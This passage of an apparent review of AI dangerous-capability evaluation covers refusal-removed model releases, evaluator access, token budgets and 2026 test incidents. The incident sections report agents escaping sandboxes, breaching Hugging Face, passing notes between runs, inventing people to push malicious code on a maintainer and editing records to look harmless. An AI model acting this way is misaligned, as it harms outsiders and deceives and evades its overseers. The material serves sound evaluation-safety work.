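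They used a paired design, in which both versions of a model attempt the same tasks under matched conditions, so neither version can get an easier set by chance. The comparison depends on the tasks that only one version passes, because tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to distinguish them. On the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a program and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one. On CVE-Bench, models attack web applications with known flaws.

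On CyberGym, the original GLM passed 22 of 120 tasks and the modified one passed 36. Both versions passed 16 tasks, only the original passed another 6, and only the modified version passed another 20. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 6 would occur about 0.9% of the time. Zabihi and Pelaseyed made four main comparisons, so they corrected for the greater chance of a fluke, which raised the figure to 3.7%. That is only just under the usual 5% limit, and the corrected figure would have been 5.9% if the two versions had had the same result on one of those 20 tasks.

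The other three comparisons showed no clear difference. On CVE-Bench, the two versions of GLM each passed 23 of 78 tasks, including three that the other failed. The modified DeepSeek passed 19 CyberGym tasks and 14 CVE-Bench tasks, while the original passed 17 of each. These results are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains or losses in performance.

Even GLM's gain on CyberGym depended on the setting. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also had results for original and modified versions of GLM hosted by companies. On the same 120 tasks, the hosted original passed 69 and the hosted modified version passed 56, the reverse of the ranking for the downloaded models. The hosted models may not have had the same weights as the downloaded ones, and the testing software and grading also differed.

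Zabihi and Pelaseyed also could not trace the modified version's extra successes to refusals by the original. Across all their comparisons, including some secondary ones, the original failed and the modified version passed in 41 cases. An AI labeller found no refusal by the original in any of them. The original hit its step limit in 18, had no record of finishing in 22, and stopped early on its own in one. However, the labeller may have missed refusals, because it saw only excerpts, and for most of the original models' runs these contained no passage in which the model might have been refusing.

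### Using such releases to measure capability

Carleo and colleagues' success does not show that a downloaded release would work as well, because they modified the models themselves, knew that the originals refused, and discarded any version that failed their checks. Zabihi and Pelaseyed relied only on the publisher's label. They did not establish that the modified releases refused less than the originals, or that refusals were the only thing the publishers had changed.

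An evaluator should therefore first count how often the original model refuses on the test. If it almost never refuses, suppressing refusals can add almost nothing to its score, and using a modified release only risks damage. If it refuses often, the evaluator can run both versions on the same tasks, several times each, and report both scores. Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran each task once per version, so luck may explain some of the tasks that only one version passed.

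A success by the modified version is still evidence of capability, whatever caused it. GLM's 36 passes show that someone with that release and those tools can do at least 30% of the CyberGym tasks, and anyone can download the release. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability, because the modification may have damaged it. Reporting the higher of the two scores partly guards against this, but if the original refuses and the modified version is damaged, both scores will be too low.

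### What developers disclose and what outsiders get

Anthropic's recent system cards give more detail about the version tested than the reports Bowen and colleagues surveyed, but readers still have to look closely. By default, Anthropic tested the final copy of Opus 5 with its safeguards. For biology, it ran several copies, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. That is the right choice for estimating capability, although it doesn't show how much refusals lower the released model's scores. For cybersecurity, it describes "all safeguards", "production safety interventions" or "default security mitigations" as off, and a reader can't tell whether the model still had its refusal training.

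The card for Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent about which version of the model Anthropic used for the biology tests. Anthropic states in the summary of findings that it ran every evaluation in the catastrophic risks chapter on the final version, but two pages later it says that several biology scores came from the earlier helpful-only version. The description beside each test is the safer guide to which one it used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, saw no meaningful change in the opening section of the next card (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

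A helpful-only model is also not necessarily the most capable version. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee criticized companies for not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through.

Outside evaluators have usually had less access to models than the developers. In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mainly tested models with the safeguards on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get only black-box access, so they can send requests and read the answers but can't examine the model's internals. They also often get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security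 Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

There are signs of improvement at Anthropic, which now gives outside evaluators a version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, a version without that training, or both. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR was studying the automation of AI research, where refusals probably matter less than they do in biology. The Institute received early copies of Opus 5 for cybersecurity tests but did not specify in its published findings whether these could refuse. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at one simulated attack on a company network, so refusals can account for at most two failures.

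The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, while a large jump in capability would require a partial view of the model's internals. Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, might suit cases where the release decision depends on the results.

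Evaluators can avoid a model's refusals without seeing inside it. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with black-box access can query a helpful-only model or have the filters turned off, and that reading the model's reasoning helps them tell whether it is refusing a task or can't do it. The developer takes a risk because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, logging what evaluators do, and giving them accounts that expire.

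An evaluator who has access only to the public product can learn something from harmless proxy tasks. On the dangerous tasks, the evaluator can at best report a range from *S* to *S* + *r*, counting everything the filters blocked in *r*. If that range is wide, the evaluator cannot use it to argue that the model is unable to do the tasks, and should ask the developer for a version that refuses less.

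## Running tests safely with safeguards switched off

A cybersecurity test shows the most about a model's ability when the filters are off, the model has internet access, the computing budget is large and the task is hard. Those conditions also make the test more dangerous. A model that only answers questions can do little harm while an evaluator reads the answers, but an agent takes actions, and with internet access it can affect people who never agreed to take part.

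In 2026 this happened in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI had deliberately opened the connection to avoid underestimating the models, and its figures can be used to check whether taking that risk raised their scores.

### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete an attack, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

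AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse, and had given the agents access to the open internet. It did this to measure what the models could do in the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and because the agents needed to download tools. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems but not from the rest of the internet.

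In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

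The agent also sent strangers messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. In one run, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts and material it had left.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public distrusted it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

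On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. But the behaviour had started on July 25, and AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

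AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents also went beyond the scope when they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

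### What the replays found

To test whether Mythos 5 had believed that everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it again (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

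*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so an honest mistake about whether the target was simulated is a poor explanation for them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

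Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, good behaviour in a simulation is no reason to trust the model with a real connection. Newer models also don't always behave better. In other simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (code that other people's programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

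### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber safeguards. It had tried to isolate the agents, which could get software packages only through an internal service. From July 8, agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of its production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

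The first warnings came in May, when agents given training tasks they could not complete began leaving one another notes in the package service. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. By July 5, OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

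Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

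| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic and its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended access | Open internet | Software packages, through an internal service | None |
| How agents got online | With permission | By exploiting the service | Through a configuration mistake |
| How the tester found out | Security alert | Suspicious activity on its own systems | Searches of old transcripts |
| Longest delay | 3 days | 11 days | About 7 months |

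Anthropic did not find the January 2026 incident until August, seven months later. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found the other three incidents but did not cover the set of transcripts containing this one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered a wider set of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

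### Whether isolation would have lowered the score

AISI accepted the risk of an open connection to get a better measurement, so it matters how much the agents' outside actions added to their scores. Schneier (2026) reports in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that Mythos 5 did not solve the challenge in any run in which it went out of bounds, so those actions added nothing to its score. Schneier attributes these failures to vigilant people, platform defences and the agents running out of tokens.

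Suppose a model succeeds in a share *S* of its runs, and in a share *X* it succeeds only by acting on outsiders. A barrier that blocks those actions and nothing else can lower the score by at most *X*:

*S* − *X* ≤ score with outside actions blocked

For Mythos 5, *X* was 0 out of 43. If the runs were independent, the formula given earlier for harmful outputs would put the true rate of such successes below 6.7% with 95% confidence. That limit is only approximate, because agents reused what others had left behind and so the runs were not fully independent. A barrier might have raised the score, since agents that wrote to strangers used up tokens they could have used for the task.

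Removing internet access altogether could still lower a score, because agents need tools and a real attacker can look up documentation and known flaws. The July results can't establish whether it does. To measure the effect, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks with and without a connection, while blocking attacks on outsiders in both cases.

During a test at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions. Effective isolation would have made the score more accurate, because succeeding with a stolen solution doesn't demonstrate the skill being tested.

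Deceiving a software maintainer is arguably a dangerous skill in itself, and a closed range can reveal attempts at it. AISI's replays brought out the same conduct against simulated people, but they could not show whether a real maintainer would have been fooled. Finding that out would take a study with people who had consented. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot reproduce real conditions perfectly and, after the recent containment failures, should not try. It wants evaluators to disclose the resulting limits along with the scores.

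### What an evaluator can control

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of including at least one such case. The rate applies to one unusual set-up, but elicitation generally involves repeating runs to get a more precise score or to find the best attempt, and each repetition is another chance for something to go wrong.

Evaluators can reduce the danger most by limiting network access. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access and is building finer controls into its cyber ranges, like those it already used in its other evaluations. Anthropic's suspension of internet access is simpler and safer, but it rules out any task that needs the live web. A stored copy of the necessary tools and documents would preserve much of the realism. OpenAI's package service was a similar compromise, but agents escaped through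 it and used it to communicate. If runs share such a service, evaluators have to secure it as part of the outer boundary. Giving each run its own copy would also keep the runs independent, but evaluators would then miss what agents can do by cooperating.

Telling the agent what is out of bounds has only minor drawbacks. It may make a cautious model avoid some legitimate approaches, and a real attacker would give no such instruction, but a success outside the permitted scope would not have been a valid score anyway. The evaluator also has to make sure that what the agent is told is true and that the task is solvable. In Anthropic's four incidents, the false statement that there was no internet gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. At both AISI and OpenAI, agents looked for other routes when a task was or seemed impossible.

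Instructions are still a weak barrier, given how often Claude worked around restrictions in the cases Anthropic reported in October. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke. In October, US agencies issued voluntary guidance on securing test environments, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

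A live monitor that only alerts a person does not reduce the model's performance. OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe, so evaluators could leave such systems on without letting them block the agent. But in a cyber test the agent is supposed to attack something, so the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the test range from attacks on anyone else, or staff will soon ignore its alerts.

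Waiting for a person may be too slow, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built that acts when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. Ending tasks makes the score less certain, just as refusals do. If a monitor had ended all nine of the Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds, the range of possible scores would have been 21 percentage points wide, even though all nine runs turned out to be failures. Blocking only the action and letting the agent continue would keep the range narrower, but would give a determined agent more chances to find a way out.

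Preset triggers should stop the whole evaluation automatically, so that the decision does not depend on how the staff on duty interpret a strange alert. OpenAI's June 27 alert involved agents communicating across runs and moving through the company's network, and either would have been a sensible trigger. Evaluators also need a rule for restarting, because OpenAI resumed after fixing the flaws it knew about, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns. Stopping does delay the work and lose evidence. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and could resume most evaluation activity only around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

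Telling affected people after an incident does not change the measured capability, so there is no scientific reason to delay it. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account, worked with it to remove what the agents had left, and contacted other affected parties. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had itself disclosed the break-in. Asking permission beforehand makes the test less realistic, because a maintainer who expects a fake contributor will be more suspicious than usual. An evaluator who thinks a warning would spoil the test can use simulated maintainers instead.

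## Choosing prompts, tools and computing budget

Even with a version of the model that rarely refuses and a safe place to run it, evaluators must decide how to instruct it, which tools to give it and how long to let it work. Poor choices lower its score, as refusals do.

### From a baseline to a held-out test

The usual procedure goes back to the 2024 guidelines of METR, formerly called ARC Evals. Evaluators divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They can try anything on the development tasks to improve the set-up, and they don't use the test tasks until the set-up is final. They then report the score on the test tasks. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

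Later guidance keeps the same structure, including a checklist that the AI Security Institute wrote for its own teams in 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final test. An evaluator with 100 tasks might divide them into sets of 4, 72 and 24.

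Evaluators first measure a baseline, the model's score with a plain prompt and only the tools the tasks require, so that they can tell how much later steps improve it. The International Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a company that hosts a model may run a degraded version.

The evaluators then run a pilot on a few tasks. They read what the model wrote and look for their own mistakes, such as a program that cuts off the end of the instructions. The Institute's checklist also includes choosing a type of analysis at this stage, so that researchers don't pick a flattering one after seeing the results.

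The evaluators then try different prompts, which they can write themselves or have a model write. When a new wording raises the score, they should check whether the model did the work better or merely refused less. When comparing several models, they should score them all the same way but can give each its own prompt, because a wording that suits one model may be a poor test of what another can do.

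Tools can matter more than wording. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested whether models could judge scientific ideas from a fixed collection of evidence. On one family of tasks, it reports accuracy near zero when models answered directly and about two-thirds when they could use tools to search the collection. A scaffold ties the tools together. At a minimum, METR wants it to let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. Scaffolds also differ in price. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a comparison in which cost varied 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks.

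There is always another prompt to try, so evaluators need a rule for stopping. Under METR's guidelines, they must first deal with every easily fixed failure on the development tasks. They can then stop once they have addressed all the other major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. Afterwards they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

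That declaration is weaker than a claim that no improvement exists, and it depends on what the team tried. The Institute therefore has its researchers report failed methods as well as successful ones, and the International Network wants a record of every change and its effect.

The final test has to use new tasks because choosing the best of many set-ups also selects for luck. Suppose the evaluators try 20 prompts on their 72 tuning tasks, and the AI system would solve 30% of such tasks in the long run with any of the prompts. If luck affects each prompt separately, the best of the 20 will score about 40%. On new tasks, its score will fall to around 30%. The International Network calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

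A large drop between the two sets may also mean that the set-up has become too specialised. METR suggests trying a less heavily tuned agent on the test tasks, in case the tuning has made performance worse. But drops are hard to interpret when the test set is small. With 24 tasks and one attempt at each, a model that succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The International Network notes that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentages in the guidance, which are only a starting point.

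### Repeated attempts

A person who fails to get a working attack from a model can usually ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 59 attempts give 95%. But evaluators can't put a benchmark's average score into this formula, because tasks differ in difficulty:

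| How an average of 5% could arise | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 5% | 64% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% | 44% |
| One task in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

The calculation has to be done separately for each task, which requires running each one several times. Detecting rare successes takes many more runs. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, an evaluator who runs the task five times has a 97.5% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program AISI has released that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing, and collects more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57 and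 97%. An evaluator could use the saved runs on tasks whose estimates are still uncertain.

Attempts are not independent if they share a cause of failure, such as a broken tool, or if agents can find what earlier agents left behind, as they did in AISI's July runs. Attempts in real attacks are often not independent either. For example, a company that notices one failed break-in may block later ones.

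The formula also counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each piece of code and see whether it works, but someone with twenty laboratory protocols may need weeks to test each one. If that person picks a protocol at random, the chance of success is still 5%, no matter how many the model wrote. Testing three raises it to 14%.

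Research on repeated sampling shows the same split. In a review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) quotes a finding that the programming system AlphaCode went from almost no correct solutions to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. It also quotes a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that when no program could check the answers, common ways of choosing among them, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

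An evaluator should therefore choose among attempts in a way the attacker could copy. Scoring the best of 20 attempts is appropriate for an exploit that either works or doesn't. For a protocol, it would be more realistic to score one answer that the model or an expert picks without seeing the marking scheme. The best-of-20 score is still worth reporting as a cautious upper estimate.

### Capability as a curve

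A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Agents use up tokens quickly because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a run in which an agent made 153 requests. It produced only a few hundred tokens in each, but the input for a single request grew to 164,000 tokens.

Until recently, larger budgets added little because agents got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI gave models 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them 1,000 turns. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success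 rate by about the same number of percentage points.

AISI's researchers then extended the work to other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it was told whether its answers were right. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if the model kept giving the same one.

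They compared scores at the budgets that other evaluators typically use with scores at much larger ones. They also calculated what would happen if the larger budget were used for one long run or split into ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
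| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

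The gains are averages over models that varied a lot, especially in mathematics, where there were only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks seem to gain almost nothing, while AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 and 10 million tokens. These figures are compatible because they start from different budgets. Most of the improvement on software came at budgets smaller than the largest already in use, so an evaluator who allowed only a million tokens would have missed it.

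The study also drew on AISI's cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted 71 short hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. The models solved about 8% of the short tasks only at budgets above 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

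These results come from a single, fairly simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on what extra computing can achieve. A better scaffold might get the same results from fewer tokens, or keep improving past the point where this one stopped.

### One long run or several short ones

Long runs let an agent build on its earlier work and recover from mistakes, while separate runs give it fresh starts. The last two columns of the table show that fresh starts helped most with questions a model answers without tools. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. The total was 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, presumably because an agent achieves very little in a run that ends before it has understood the software.

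In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation based on individual tasks. Successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of budgets. If a task takes about 10 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens will probably all fail, and the formula for repeated attempts can't predict what one run of 10 million would do. The curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth because this steep rise happens at different budgets for different tasks.

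On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but ten fresh starts raised the success rate by 28 points, to 78%. HealthBench gives partial credit, and in this comparison an answer passed if it beat the median score, so each new answer was another chance to pass. A patient has no marking scheme and might not know which of the ten answers was best, so the 78% overstates how much most users would benefit.

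The longer runs have a milder version of this problem, because McFadyen and colleagues scored each model on its best submission even when it got no feedback on which one was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when models got feedback on whether their answers were right and 9 points when they didn't.

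Fresh starts helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who uses repeated short runs because they worked well for older models may therefore underestimate newer ones.

### Telling a plateau from a cut-off

When scores stop rising, the model may have reached its limit, or the evaluator may have stopped it too soon. The simplest check is the slope at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues take the score at the full budget, subtract the score at half the budget, and divide by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

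slope at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / 0.301

A model that solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 41% with 50 million is still gaining 3.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The study treats a gain below 1 point as a sign of levelling off. By that measure, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

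The threshold is so sensitive that, with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 355 runs count as continued improvement. This is the safer way to err when testing for dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator's likely mistake is to spend more money than necessary.

Checking how failed runs ended also helps show whether the budget caused a low score. In the power-electronics study, an agent called Flash-Next had to build simulations within a limit of 115,000 output tokens. It passed only 1 of 48 runs because it used up its budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. The limit had caused almost all of the low score. The energy used per solved task also fell by a factor of at least eight, because fewer runs were wasted. On HealthBench, by contrast, at least 99% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and hardly any reached the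 limit.

An agent may also run out of tokens because it doesn't know how many it has left. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* found that an agent given a notice of its remaining budget used the notice to stop in time. The stated limit seemed to matter less than the enforced one. In four control runs, the task text still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens while the real limit was twice that, and the agent passed all four. METR had already suggested in its guidelines that scaffolds show the remaining budget.

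Even a real plateau applies only to the set-up that was tested. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other models. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, the agents kept refining their initial strategy and did not find a better one. More tokens would help little there, but a prompt that suggests another strategy might. An evaluator who reaches a plateau should therefore go back to prompts and tools before concluding that the model can't do better.

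More computing can lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for competition mathematics problems, and accuracy peaked at about 12,000. McFadyen and colleagues' curves could not show such a decline because once a run succeeded, it counted as a success from then on. When the agent has to commit to a single answer, evaluators should test several budgets and report the best score rather than assume the largest budget produced it.

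Evaluators can plot most of the curve of score against budget from a single set of long runs by working out what the score would have been at each lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for security agents. Larger budgets helped on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, though some models gained much more than others. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for less than $0.80 per task, and spending more did not meaningfully improve its score. However, METR points out that an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. Cutting off long runs can therefore underestimate what the agent would achieve if it knew from the start that its budget was small.

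### How the budget changes the apparent speed of progress

Evaluators often track progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its short hacking tasks. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

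A low token limit shortens the measured time horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens an agent used in a successful run with the time a person would take. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, and millions on tasks that take an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that distinguish a strong model from a weaker one.

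Newer models also gain more from additional tokens, so a low limit hides more of their ability than of their predecessors'. For models released in the year before the study, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. To see the size of the effect, take AISI's earlier estimate, made at 2.5 million tokens, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. (The earlier estimate covers a somewhat longer period, so this is only an illustration.)

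Averages hide the fact that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Fixing a low token budget can also help evaluators rank models when the tasks have become too easy. METR quotes an AISI post explaining that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that their horizons couldn't be calculated. But the horizon measured under such a limit is then a poor guide to the longest task a model could do.

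### How much computing an adversary would use

One objection to large budgets is that no real user puts in unlimited effort. A score that costs a fortune to reach may be a poor guide to what criminals will do with a product, and if evaluators keep spending until something works, almost any model will eventually look dangerous.

This is a good argument for stating a budget, but not for setting a small one. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, which many individuals could afford. Evaluators pay more than an attacker with one target because they have to repeat many tasks. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 107 tasks would cost $5,350, and evaluators would have to pay again for each new set-up they tested in full.

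Well-funded adversaries can spend far more. According to lecture slides from Stanford's CS224R course (2026), safety evaluations usually have a budget below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. That would buy a million of AISI's average runs. In the abstract of his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown calls for curves of performance against computing and for safety frameworks that account for realistic heavy use. An evaluator can use such a curve to find the score for a novice with a subscription and the score for a state. McFadyen and colleagues want results at low budgets reported too, because they indicate how widely available a capability is.

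Above some budget, an adversary would do better to hire people than to run an agent. In a separate study, METR (2026) proposes measuring this budget, which it calls the "expenditure horizon". Its example is a contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Above the expenditure horizon, the model adds less to what a well-funded group could already do. The comparison is less reassuring when the adversary is a novice, who may not be able to find an expert willing to help with a crime.

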